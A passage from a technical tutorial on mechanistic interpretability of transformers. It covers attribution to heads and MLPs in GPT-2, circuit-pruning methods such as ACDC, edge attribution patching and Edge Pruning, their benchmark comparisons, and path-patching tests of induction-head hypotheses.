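Only a few heads, all in the last layers, had a large effect. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 made the logit difference fall sharply, so these heads normally push the output towards the right name. Patching 10.7 or 11.10, the two heads that hurt performance, made it rise.

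Matched prompts also help screen out components that write a lot on every input. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, start from direct attribution and pass each component's credit back to the earlier components that fed it. In GPT-2 small, layer-0 components received high credit with or without the task. When the researchers switched from IOI prompts to three-name prompts, circuit heads in layers 2 to 6 appeared among these earlier components 30 to 70 percentage points less often. The rates for layer-0 components barely changed, which suggests that they act like a constant offset.

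### Two tests for copying

Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 are the name mover heads. They attend mostly to the indirect object, so *Interpretability in the Wild* hypothesizes that they copy whichever name they attend to.

In their first test, they plotted a head's attention to a name against the dot product of the head's output with that name's unembedding vector. Across 500 samples, the correlation was above 0.81. They left the final LayerNorm's scaling out of the dot products because approximations that included it were complicated and gave similar results.

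The second test examined the OV circuit alone, using many different names. The researchers took the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP and multiplied it by the head's W_OV, as if the head attended only there. They then applied the final LayerNorm and the unembedding, and checked whether the name's logit was among the five highest. For each of the three name movers, it was among the five highest in more than 95% of 1,000 samples. The average head scored below 20%.

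Heads 10.7 and 11.10 also attend to names but write in the opposite direction, so the researchers called them negative name mover heads. With the sign of W_OV reversed, their copy score was 98%, compared with 12% for an average head. They speculated that these heads hedge the model's predictions, which would limit its loss when it is wrong. In *Copy Suppression* (2023), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues later explained 10.7 as a head that suppresses tokens the model is about to copy, and found that most of its effect on the loss comes through its direct path to the logits.

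The copy score takes attention as given, so it doesn't explain why a name mover attends to Mary rather than John. It is also unclear whether larger models use the same arrangement. In GPT-2 medium, the IOI researchers again found only a few heads with large direct effects, but not all of them attended to the two names.

### What an MLP writes

An MLP's direct contribution splits further into one contribution per neuron. If a neuron's activation is 2 and its fixed output vector, after normalisation, has a dot product of 0.3 with u_Mary − u_John, the neuron contributes 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 to the logit difference.

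An MLP's direct contribution to the logits is as easy to calculate as a head's, but harder to explain. A head's attention weights show which positions its output came from, and W_OV is a fixed linear map, so a researcher can trace "Mary" in the output back to "Mary" in the prompt. An MLP's neurons are nonlinear, so its output can't be traced back to the prompt in the same way.

In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) studied prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", for which GPT-2 small favours endings above 32. They replaced the last two digits of the start year with 01 and patched each component's resulting output into its direct path to the logits, leaving what it sends to later layers unchanged. MLPs 8 to 11 and head 9.1 had the largest direct effects.

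They then multiplied each component's output by W_U to see which years it raised. The heads raised the start year, 32 here, which is a wrong answer but gives the MLPs a number to compare with. So a component can write in a token's direction to inform later layers, even when the model should not output that token. MLPs 9 and 10 raised the years above the start year, and MLP 11 raised roughly the first 50 of them. No single neuron in MLP 10 produced that layer's pattern, but the top ten together did so imperfectly.

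Dividing an MLP's direct effect by its total effect, which includes its influence on later components, can help separate MLPs that write the answer from those that prepare it. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) used this ratio on GPT-J, a 28-layer model. Patching eleven MLPs recovered 95% of the effect of patching all 28. Those in layers 19 to 27 had higher ratios, which suggests that they write the answer to the logits. Those in layers 14 to 18 had lower ratios, and their outputs closely fit an intermediate representation of the sum.

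### Freezing the final LayerNorm

Direct attribution uses the σ from the unaltered run, but removing a component changes the stream and therefore σ. In the four-entry example, removing head A leaves (−1, 2, 0, −1), whose σ is 1.22. The logit difference becomes −2/1.22, or −1.63, so it falls by 4.63 instead of 4.

| Component | Contribution with σ frozen | Fall in logit difference with σ recomputed |
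|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.0 | −0.79 |
| Head A | 4.0 | 4.63 |
| Head B | −1.5 | −0.53 |
| MLP | 0.5 | −0.16 |

The embedding writes nothing that distinguishes the two names, but removing it shrinks σ, which magnifies the difference between their logits. For the MLP, even the sign changes.

*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) measured this error for the attention heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 passages. The average error was 49% of the average direct effect (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%). By the same measure, the error in the table above is 50%.

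However, they measured the logit of the correct token, not a logit difference. On one prompt in the TransformerLens tutorial, Mary's logit is 18.09 and John's is 15.35. Ignoring bias terms, a 1% fall in σ raises Mary's logit by about 0.18 but raises the difference between the two logits by only 0.03. So the relative error is probably smaller than 49% for heads like the name movers, which mainly affect the difference.

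Baroni and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2 models to work without LayerNorm by replacing σ with a fixed average, which makes each LayerNorm a linear map. Replacing every σ at once damaged the model irreparably, so they replaced one at a time and let the model adjust in between. A training penalty kept the residual stream's spread similar across positions.

Removing the LayerNorms from GPT-2 small took 300 training steps. The altered model's loss on web text was 3.08, compared with 3.01 for a copy fine-tuned for the same amount with its LayerNorms kept. For the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL, the gap was 0.03, although the altered model did extremely badly on a few passages from another dataset. Direct attribution had no error in the altered GPT-2 small.

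The altered models are also overconfident. In GPT-2 medium, the average entropy of the predictions (a measure of uncertainty) fell from 2.86 to 2.53. Three neurons that normally regulate confidence through LayerNorm no longer had any effect. The researchers describe the altered models' internals as similar but not identical to the originals', so a circuit found in one version still needs to be checked in the other.

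### When later components erase a write

A head's output may not survive to the end of the model. Dao, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a case of this in a four-layer model called GELU-4L. They followed the output of head 0.2 through the layers with a measure called the projection ratio:

```
projection ratio  =  (a · b) / (b · b)
```

Here b is the head's output and a is the residual stream at a later point. The ratio is 1 if b is still fully present and 0 if nothing remains in its direction. Across 300 passages, the median was about 1 until the end of layer 1, then dropped to about 0 after the attention heads in layer 2. Six of those heads wrote in the direction opposite to b, with a combined ratio of −0.90. When the researchers subtracted head 0.2's output from the value inputs of the layer-2 heads, those heads erased much less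 of it.

The contributions still add up in such a case, but they are misleading. If an early head contributes +2 and later heads respond with a total of −1.8, the net effect on the logits is only +0.2, yet a table of contributions would show one large positive component and several negative ones.

Dao and colleagues built four prompts on which head 0.2 seems to help the model choose the right word. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", where the model prefers "bottom" to "top" by 1.07. A head that really helped with this choice would have to respond to the words in the prompt. But when they gave head 0.2 unrelated text of the same length, its direct attribution hardly changed. They also tested the four other heads with the highest attributions on these prompts, and those attributions changed a great deal.

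Swapping the input is therefore a useful check, and path patching from a matched prompt already does this. However, path patching can miss the erasure of information that varies between prompts. Suppose one head writes "Mary" and later heads erase it. Path patching holds the later heads fixed, so they still subtract "Mary" after the patch has removed it, and the first head appears to matter. Researchers can detect this by letting the later heads recompute, or by following the projection ratio from layer to layer. This check matters most for early heads, because more components come after them.

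Recomputing also shows how much the remaining components compensate for those removed. When Oskin removed the components with the largest direct contributions, the predicted token's logit fell by only 42% to 50% of the drop expected from attribution. Removing components also shrinks the residual stream, and the final LayerNorm inflates the logits in response. Oskin therefore prefers to measure damage by the gap between the predicted token's logit and that of its strongest competitor.

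Direct attribution can also miss important components. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) ranks later MLPs as a more serious source of error than LayerNorm or later attention heads. If a head's output points towards the answer only after an MLP has transformed it, no linear reading of that output will reveal the head's role. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in mathematics, found late heads in Google's Gemma with a direct attribution of zero. Removing them still changed how strongly the model preferred the sign it had written, because they acted through later MLPs. To find such heads, researchers have to test the edges into the MLPs as well as those into the logits.

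## Pruning the graph to the edges that matter

Once researchers know which components write to the logits, they need to find what feeds those components. In GPT-2 small, this means choosing among 32,491 edges. Pruning algorithms differ in how they score an edge and in whether the score accounts for edges already removed.

A graph with five edges can show the main differences. On the original prompt, heads A and B each write 5 into an MLP called M, which outputs the sum of its inputs, capped at 4. Heads C and D write 0.2 and −1 directly to the logits. On the matched prompt, every component writes 0.

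```
A (5) ───┐
         ├──> M = min(A + B, 4) ──┐
B (5) ───┘                        │
C (0.2) ──────────────────────────┼──> logit difference = M + C + D = 3.2
D (−1) ───────────────────────────┘
```

Either A or B alone would keep M at 4, so each is a backup for the other. D works against the right answer, as the negative name movers do in IOI.

### ACDC: testing one edge at a time

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* turned the usual hand search into an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery):

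1. Run the model on the matched prompts and store every component's output.
2. Start at the output node with all edges in place. Pick one incoming edge and replace the value it carries with the stored one.
3. Rerun the model and measure the KL divergence from the full model's predictions. If it has risen by less than a threshold τ, remove the edge for good. Otherwise, restore it.
4. When no incoming edges are left to test, move back to the next node, and continue to the input.

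Each test runs on the graph as pruned so far. For the toy graph, let τ be 0.5 and use the gap from the full logit difference of 3.2 in place of KL divergence:

| Edge tested | Logit difference without it | Rise in the gap | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| M → output | −0.8 | 4.0 | Keep |
| D → output | 4.2 | 1.0 | Keep |
| C → output | 3.0 | 0.2 | Remove |
| B → M | 3.0 | 0.0 | Remove |
| A → M | −1.0 | 4.0 | Keep |

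The three remaining edges give a logit difference of 3.0. B was removed only because it was tested before A. Testing A first would have removed A and kept B. The ACDC researchers report one case in which the order affected their results. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that repeated runs on a real model can also keep different edges that serve the same function.

On the greater-than task, where GPT-2 small completes a second year so that it is later than the first, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. Manual work had already found all 68, and they covered all five component types in the manual circuit.

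The algorithm was worse at finding components that hurt performance. If the search uses the logit difference as its score, removing D looks like an improvement because the score rises from 3.2 to 4.2. On IOI, such searches missed the negative heads. Searches that used KL divergence found them only at very small thresholds.

Another weakness of the threshold is that it limits the damage from each removal but not the total damage. Ten edges like C, each worth 0.2, would all pass the test, and removing them all would change the logit difference by 2.

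ACDC is also sensitive to the replacement values. On two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, it performed poorly with values from corrupted inputs but recovered the circuits perfectly with zeros.

This search is too slow for large models because every edge needs its own forward pass. A search on 50 IOI prompts takes about eight minutes on one GPU. CodeLlama-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model for writing code, has 3.88 million edges. If the time grows with both the number of edges and the size of the model, the same search would take more than two months.

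### Edge attribution patching: estimating every edge at once

Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces these separate runs with a linear estimate. Suppose component u writes a_u on the original prompt and a_u′ on the matched one, and a later node v reads u's output as part of its input x_v. Patching the edge changes x_v by a_u′ − a_u. If L is the metric, a first-order Taylor expansion gives:

```
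fall in L from patching u → v  ≈  (a_u − a_u′) · ∂L/∂x_v
```

One forward pass on each prompt gives a_u and a_u′ for every component. One backward pass from the original run gives the gradient ∂L/∂x_v for every node. Scoring each edge then takes a single dot product, and the researcher keeps the edges with the highest scores.

The estimate is exact for edges into the logits if the final LayerNorm's scale is frozen, because the rest of the route is linear. It fails where a nonlinear function has levelled off. Suppose A is the only head feeding M, and A's output is 5 and M's is 4. Removing A's output lowers M to 0, so the true effect is 4. But a small change to A's output leaves M at 4, so the gradient and the estimate are both zero. The same happens when a head already puts nearly all its attention on one token.

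Integrated gradients reduce this problem by averaging the gradient at several points between the two prompts:

```
fall in L  ≈  (a_u − a_u′) · average of ∂L/∂x_v over Z points between the prompts
```

We can measure the gradient at five points, 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the way from the matched prompt to the original. If A's output grows in proportion, its values at these points are 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5. The gradient of M with respect to A's output is 1 at the first four points and 0 at the last, so the average is 0.8. Multiplying this by 5, the total change in A's output, gives 4, the true effect.

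With both heads back in the graph, the scores are:

| Edge | True effect of removing it alone | EAP | EAP with integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| M → output | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| D → output | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| C → output | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| A → M | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| B → M | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |

Keeping the three edges with the largest EAP scores, regardless of sign, leaves only the edges from M, D and C to the output. M then has no input from either head, the logit difference is −0.8, and the model gives the wrong answer. Keeping the four edges with the largest integrated gradients scores gives a logit difference of 3.0, the same as ACDC's circuit. This four-edge circuit has one more edge than ACDC's, but it also shows that both heads can drive M.

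Even the true effects in the table don't reveal that A and B matter, because each was measured with the other in place. ACDC removes the first before testing the second, so it finds the second.

The method has two common versions. EAP-IG-inputs interpolates between the two prompts' input embeddings, while EAP-IG-activations interpolates internal activations layer by layer. *MIB*, the interpretability benchmark, uses five steps for both, so the inputs version takes about five passes and the activations version takes about five per layer, or about 60 in GPT-2 small.

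### Learned masks: training a switch for every edge

A third approach treats pruning as an optimisation problem over all the edges together. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, froze the model's weights and gave each edge from j to i a trainable mask z_ji between 0 and 1. The mask mixes the value y_j from the original prompt with the value y_j′ from the corrupted one:

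```
input to node i  =  Σ_j [ z_ji · y_j  +  (1 − z_ji) · y_j′ ]

loss  =  KL(full model ‖ masked model)  +  λ₁(t − s)  +  λ₂(t − s)²
```

Here s is the share of edges removed so far, and t is a target that rises during training. The researchers adjust λ₁ and λ₂ as training proceeds so that s keeps moving toward t. Afterwards they round each mask to 0 or 1 and keep the edges whose mask is 1.

Rounding the masks after training can break a circuit. In the toy graph, masks of 0.4 on both A and B still supply M with 2 + 2 = 4, so the model's output doesn't change during training, but rounding at 0.5 then removes both. Edge Pruning makes such intermediate values less likely by drawing each mask at random from a distribution that extends slightly below 0 and above 1, then clipping the value to between 0 and 1, so that many masks are exactly 0 or 1 during training.

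High sparsity was hard to reach with edge masks alone, so the researchers also gave each component a mask that can switch off all of the component's outgoing edges. On IOI with many templates, Edge Pruning found circuits with 2.65 times fewer edges than the next-best method at the same faithfulness. The researchers scored these circuits on prompts held out from the search, whereas earlier studies had reused the search prompts.

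The method also scaled to CodeLlama-13B. On a Boolean expressions task, it found one circuit for prompts with worked examples and another for prompts with instructions. Each had about 0.04% of the model's edges, or roughly 1,600. The larger circuit contained 62.7% of the smaller one's edges, and each circuit worked well on the other kind of prompt.

The main drawback is memory use. Each node can read a different mixture of earlier outputs, so the GPU has to store those outputs separately instead of keeping one running sum.

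DiscoGP, a related method, learns masks for individual weights as well as edges. Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026), in *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models*, describe its loss as three terms:

```
loss  =  fidelity  +  λ_c · completeness  +  λ_s · sparsity
```

The fidelity term is the negative log-probability that the circuit gives to the original model's answer. The completeness term pushes the output of everything outside the circuit towards a uniform distribution, so that the circuit can't leave out a second mechanism that also solves the task. The sparsity term is the average of the masks' probability-like scores.

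Training so many masks can create a network that solves the task instead of finding one that was already there. Wei and colleagues checked for this with HuBERT, a speech model. On a task with 15 vowels, a frozen HuBERT with a trained classifier scored 79.8% on test data, and its DiscoGP circuit scored 89.2%. Masks trained on a copy with frozen random weights still scored 77.3%, so only the 12-point gap between the two circuits is clear evidence of something HuBERT learned in training. The ACDC paper reports a milder version of this problem in its tests of an older mask-based method on networks with scrambled weights.

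A mask can also work with optimal ablation. Li and Janson train the masks and the replacement constants together, using uniform gradient sampling. This needs no matched prompts, but the constants are additional trained parameters, so the same random-network check is worth running.

### Information flow routes: pruning without a second prompt

All of the methods so far are based on what would happen if an edge carried something else. Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, instead measure how much each edge contributes to the sum it enters. They start from the final residual stream for one prediction, keep the incoming vectors whose share exceeds a threshold, and repeat the step at the source of each vector they keep. The procedure needs only one forward pass.

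For a total y with parts z_1, z_2 and so on, the share of part z_j is:

```
proximity(z_j)   =  max( ‖y‖₁ − ‖z_j − y‖₁ , 0 )
importance(z_j)  =  proximity(z_j) / sum of all the proximities
```

Here ‖y‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of y's entries. Suppose three components write (4, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), for a total of (3, 1). Their proximities are 2, 1 and 0, so their shares are 67%, 33% and 0%. The third component changes the total, but its share is 0% because it points the other way. This measure could therefore easily miss heads that work against the answer.

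On 50 IOI prompts, the method took five seconds, compared with eight minutes for ACDC. The routes included most of the heads in the hand-traced circuit, but also heads that were active on almost every prompt. These generic heads disappeared when the researchers subtracted the results for prompts with three unrelated names.

Ferrando and Voita argue that patching is fragile because it depends on the choice of comparison prompt. Their example is the greater-than task, where the original study replaced the last two digits of the start year with 01. By their measure, the same heads were important for both prompts, and the greater-than heads mattered less only when the digits were 00. But the two methods measure different things. A head that copies 32 on one prompt and 01 on the other may contribute equally to both, and patching will still detect it because the copied number differs.

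Attribution graphs, which use sparse features instead of heads and MLPs, need a similar pruning step before anyone can read them.

### How the methods compare

MIB compares these methods on GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). Its tasks are IOI, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. It scores a method's circuits over a range of sizes instead of choosing one threshold. At each size, it computes:

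```
f  =  [ m(circuit) − m(empty circuit) ]  /  [ m(full model) − m(empty circuit) ]
```

Here m is the logit difference between the original prompt's answer and the matched prompt's. An f of 1 means that the circuit's logit difference equals the model's. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve of f and the line at 1, so lower is better. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, so higher is better. Circuits that leave out harmful components get a higher CPR, even if they then outperform the model.

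The table gives CMD scores computed with values from matched prompts in place of those from the missing edges. The last two rows come from a competition described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025).

| Method | GPT-2, IOI | Qwen, IOI | Gemma, IOI | Qwen, colours | Llama, easy science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
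| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | 0.36 | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Uniform gradient sampling | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | 0.20 | – |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Attribution patching of whole nodes | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
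| Several methods' scores averaged | 0.03 | 0.02 | – | 0.04 | – |
| EAP-IG with unstable edges removed | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.08 | – |

EAP-IG-inputs does best on average across both of MIB's metrics. Exact patching does surprisingly badly on Qwen, perhaps because its long running time forced the researchers to use fewer prompts. It also tests each edge with all the others in place, so it would miss both A and B in the toy graph. Whole-node circuits score poorly partly because MIB counts all of a node's outgoing edges towards the circuit's size.

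The competition's entrants improved on the baselines mainly by making scores more reliable. One team averaged three kinds of EAP score with Edge Pruning scores, and initialized the Edge Pruning masks from EAP-IG scores so training would converge faster. This gave a CPR of 2.43 on GPT-2's IOI task, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG-inputs. Another team recomputed edge scores on repeated resamples of the training prompts, dropped edges whose sign kept changing, and reserved part of the circuit for edges with positive scores. A third team scored whole paths instead of edges. Its method matched the best CMD on GPT-2's IOI task but did poorly on Qwen's, with a CMD of 0.57.

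Differences between the best CMD scores are a poor guide to how well methods find small circuits. CMD covers circuits with 0 to 100% of the edges, so those with up to 1% make up only a hundredth of the range. A method whose circuits recovered nothing below that size would score only about 0.01 worse. ACDC's greater-than circuit is this small, with 68 edges, or 0.2% of GPT-2 small's graph. For anyone who wants a circuit small enough to read, comparing f at that size is more useful.

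MIB also includes a model trained to use a known IOI circuit, so researchers can check whether a method ranks the real edges above the others. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one averages about 0.5. EAP-IG-activations scored 0.81 and EAP-IG-inputs 0.71. EAP scored 0.78 with mean replacement values and 0.73 with matched prompts, although matched prompts gave it a far better CMD score on GPT-2's IOI task (0.03, compared with 0.29 for mean values). This is probably because MIB also uses matched prompts to calculate CMD, which favors methods that search with them.

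### Pruning components before edges

GPT-2 small has far fewer components than edges, so removing components first can save a lot of work. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Circuit Discovery* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) trains masks for attention and MLP blocks, heads and neurons in a single run. As in Edge Pruning, the masks mix original and corrupted values, and the loss adds a sparsity penalty to the KL divergence. Removing a block also removes everything inside it.

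| Method, on IOI | Heads kept | KL divergence from the model | Logit difference | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 116 | 2.447 | −0.18 | 72.8 GB |
| Edge Pruning | 41 | 0.360 | 3.21 | 33.4 GB |
| Node pruning | 21 | 0.600 | 3.20 | 6.3 GB |

Node pruning kept half as many heads as Edge Pruning, but its circuit was somewhat less faithful. On the greater-than task, it kept fewer heads (28 versus 74) and was more faithful (a KL divergence of 0.006 versus 0.039). It could also prune inside components. On IOI, it removed a third of the MLPs' hidden neurons, although no MLP could be removed entirely.

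On the IOI task, however, node pruning removed every head in the eight layers after the first, including those that steer the name movers in the hand-traced circuit. This is possibly because the corrupted prompts changed the names but kept them in the same order, so the removed heads still signaled which position held the repeated name. A small set of components may therefore depend on information that reaches it through the "removed" ones. Node masks also don't show which of the remaining components read from each other.

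Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *APP*, use pruning to narrow the search for path patching. They score each head with FLAP, a method for compressing models that combines the size of weights with activation statistics. FLAP alone tends to remove heads that matter only for the task, so they also compute a contrastive score:

```
contrastive score  =  |weight|  ×  ‖ activation on original prompts − activation on corrupted prompts ‖
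```

This score has the opposite weakness, because it misses heads that a task needs but that behave the same on both kinds of prompt. The researchers therefore run automated path patching on every head that either method selects.

Across four models and five tasks, this cut the number of heads by 56% on average and the running time by 60% to 93%. Running time can fall by more than the number of heads because path patching tests pairs of heads, and keeping 44% of the heads leaves only about 19% of the pairs.

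On IOI in GPT-2 small, full path patching found 21 heads that restored 97% of the logit difference. The accelerated version found 18 of them plus one other, and restored 82%. In GPT-2 large, the accelerated version found fewer than half of the 193 heads that full path patching found, although that larger set may include heads that the task doesn't need. The second stage can't recover heads discarded in the first, so it makes sense to retest a sample of them before trusting the result. Methods that turn a circuit into a program also prune in several stages and have the same risk.

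### How much of the graph a prediction needs

A circuit only has to explain one behaviour on a set of matched prompts. Two 2026 studies from the same group differ widely on how much of the graph a model needs to reproduce all of its probabilities on ordinary text.

Both adapted information flow routes and set the removed edges to zero. They scored each edge by the size of the vector it carries and measured error by total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. In *Sparse or Dense?*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models with up to 13 billion parameters and concluded that computation is generally dense. Error fell roughly linearly as they added edges. In OLMo2-7B, a subgraph with 30% of the edges could reproduce at most the top 20% of the probability mass, about enough to get the most likely token right.

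A few months later, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, found that much smaller subgraphs were enough. Across ten models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, about 0.1% of the edges recovered the most likely token, and 1% recovered the top 40% to 60% of the probability mass. Recovering the rest of the distribution took many times more edges.

The methods differed mainly in how they chose edges. The earlier study applied one size threshold to the whole model. The later one compared each edge only with others entering the same node, then repeatedly added the best edge available. Vectors in a transformer's residual stream tend to grow with depth, so a single threshold may have favoured late layers and removed the early ones that feed them.

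The later result is stronger evidence on this point, because finding a small subgraph that works proves that one exists, while a search that finds only a large subgraph may have missed a smaller one. Even 1% could be an overestimate, because zero ablation can disrupt later layers.

These subgraphs are still too large to read. The studies count a separate edge for every head and every pair of token positions. A 100-token input to a model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer therefore has about five million edges, and 0.1% of them is about 5,000. Task circuits can be much smaller because the matched prompt supplies everything the two prompts have in common.

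In both studies, models also needed more edges when they were less certain of the next token and when that token was rare. The correlation with uncertainty was weak, averaging 0.22 in the later study, but it suggests that a circuit size that suits one set of prompts may be too small for another.

### Choosing a method

| Situation | Reasonable starting point | Main thing to check |
|---|---|---|
| Small model with good matched prompts | ACDC | Whether other thresholds and edge orders give different circuits |
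| Larger model with good matched prompts | EAP-IG-inputs | Whether edge signs hold across resampled prompts |
| Smallest faithful circuit, with plenty of GPU memory | Edge Pruning, started from EAP-IG scores | Held-out prompts, and the same training on a random network |
| No matched prompts, or one unusual prediction | Information flow routes | Generic heads, and heads that write against the answer |
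| Only a list of components, or limited memory | Node pruning | What information the removed components still carry |
| Path patching by hand on a large model | FLAP and contrastive scores first | A sample of the discarded heads |

For most work with matched prompts, EAP-IG-inputs is the best default. It needs little enough compute to run several times, and it did well on every MIB task. Its scores are still estimates for single edges, so the next step is to build circuits of several sizes from them and run each one with all the other edges patched. If the logit difference collapses in circuits below a certain size, ACDC can take the smallest circuit that still works and test its edges one by one, which takes seconds with a few hundred edges left instead of 32,491.

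## Enumerating the surviving paths and testing them

Pruning leaves a set of edges, and one edge can belong to many paths. If an MLP reads from two heads and writes to both the logits and a later MLP, four paths run through it, and perhaps only one carries the information that matters. Researchers find out which paths matter by listing them and rerunning the model with some of them corrupted. The standard test is path patching, which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended in 2023 from single connections to any set of paths.

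### A separate input for every path

Paths share components, which makes them hard to corrupt one at a time. Take a model with two layers, f0 and f1, each of which adds its output to the stream:

```
A(x)  =  f0(x) + x
G(x)  =  f1(A(x)) + A(x)
```

Both f1 and the final output read A. Changing f0's output would therefore alter two paths at once, the one through f1 and the one that skips it. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues avoid this with an operation called treeify. Wherever several later components read the same value, they copy the whole computation behind that value, so that each reader has its own copy. The graph becomes a tree with a separate input for each of its four paths:

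```
G_T(x0, x1, x2, x3)  =  f1( f0(x3) + x2 )  +  f0(x1)  +  x0
```

With the same prompt in all four places, G_T equals G. A hypothesis is a claim that only certain paths matter. To test it, the researchers feed the original prompt to those paths and a counterfactual prompt to all the others. If the hypothesis is right, the output should barely change.

For example, let f0 double its input and f1 square its input. The original input is 1 and the counterfactual input is 0. The normal output is 3² + 3 = 12.

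| Path given the counterfactual | Calculation | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| x0: straight to the output | 3² + 2 + 0 | 11 | 1 |
| x1: through f0 | 3² + 0 + 1 | 10 | 2 |
| x2: through f1 | 2² + 2 + 1 | 7 | 5 |
| x3: through f0, then f1 | 1² + 2 + 1 | 4 | 8 |
| x2 and x3 together | 0² + 2 + 1 | 3 | 9 |
| All four | 0² + 0 + 0 | 0 | 12 |

The four separate changes add up to 16, but corrupting everything changes the output by only 12. The mismatch comes from f1, which squares the sum of its inputs from x2 and x3. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* derives a similar interaction term for any two edges that enter the same input of a component. So a nonlinear model's output isn't a sum over its paths, even after treeifying. We can intervene on each path separately, but to find the combined effect of a set of paths, we need to test them together.

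Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues score a hypothesis by its average unexplained effect (AUE), which they compare with the average total effect (ATE) of corrupting every path:

```
AUE  =  average of δ( normal output, output with the unimportant paths corrupted )
ATE  =  average of δ( normal output, output with all paths corrupted )

proportion explained  =  1 − AUE / ATE
```

The averages run over pairs of prompts, and δ is any measure of difference, such as KL divergence or the absolute change in loss. In the example, treating x0 as unimportant leaves 1 of 12 unexplained, for a score of 92%, while treating x3 as unimportant leaves 8 of 12 unexplained, for a score of 33%. Scores can fall below zero, because corrupting some of the paths can do more damage than corrupting them all. Scores can also be misleadingly high. If δ is the change in loss and the model is usually right and confident, corrupting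 every path raises the loss so much that even a poor hypothesis scores near 100%.

All the unimportant paths receive the same counterfactual prompt. Suppose f0 outputs −x, which erases x from the stream. If x0 and x1 both take the counterfactual value 5, the two paths still cancel (5 − 5 = 0), but if one takes 5 and the other 2, they leave a remainder that the model would never produce. Sharing one counterfactual also saves computation, since the software can compute f0's response once and reuse it.

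### Four hypotheses about induction

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used these scores to test the textbook account of induction heads, in which a previous-token head labels each position and a later head attends to positions with a matching label. Their model had two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs. Head 0.0 attended to the previous token, and heads 1.5 and 1.6 looked like induction heads. They measured the absolute change in loss at every token in 100,000 passages of web text, so that increases and decreases couldn't cancel. Feeding another passage to every path through the two induction heads changed the loss by an average of 0.702 per token, which they used as the 0% mark.

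Call the repeated pattern "A B … A". At the second A, the induction head should attend to B and copy it. The initial hypothesis makes one claim about each of the head's inputs:

- The value depends only on token B, read straight from the embedding.
- The query depends only on the second A, also read straight from the embedding.
- The key at B depends only on what head 0.0 wrote there.

The researchers tested each claim alone and then all three together, and added paths when the scores were low:

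| Hypothesis | Value | Query | Key | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 64.1% | 48.7% | 53.3% | 28.2% |
| Plus the same tokens read through layer-0 heads | 86.2% | 72.6% | 55.8% | 48.6% |
| Plus a window of recent tokens | – | – | – | 55.2% |
| Plus direct matching by head 1.5 | – | – | – | 73.5% |

The textbook account explained little more than a quarter of what the two heads do. The first correction came from the layer-0 attention patterns, which showed that several layer-0 heads attend partly to their own position and write a transformed copy of the current token there. The induction heads had apparently learned to read these copies as well as the embedding. Accounting for the copies added more than 20 points for both values and queries.

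The new key hypothesis barely changed the key score. It let every layer-0 head pass on the token just before B, but it also stopped head 0.0 from using anything earlier. The researchers inferred that earlier tokens matter and noticed that head 0.6 attends to several recent ones, which could let the model match longer patterns such as "A1 A2 B … A1 A2". Allowing a window of three tokens raised the combined score to 55.2%. The corrected 2021 diagram of a two-layer model shows a similar connection.

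To find what was still missing, the researchers fixed one passage, patched head 1.5's unexplained paths using many other passages, and recorded the signed change in loss at each token. The patched model did worse on repeats of "Bat" (from the surname Batiste) and "Newport". It did better on "Jazz" in a passage that mentions the Newport Folk Festival and then the Newport Jazz Festival, because the full model predicted "Folk" after the second "Newport".

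They concluded that head 1.5 also has a simpler behavior, which they call parroting, in which it attends to tokens that tend to recur, whatever came before them. The hypothesis left 24% of the effect unexplained on tokens where induction helps, but 54% on repeats of uncommon tokens. Letting head 1.5's keys depend on the attended token itself brought the score to 73.5%.

Adding paths generally raises the score, since a hypothesis that includes every path gets 100% by definition. A higher score is informative when it comes from adding only a few paths and those paths suggest a mechanism, as the layer-0 copies did. Even so, about a quarter of the effect remained unexplained in a model with only 16 heads.

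### From the name movers back to the repeated name

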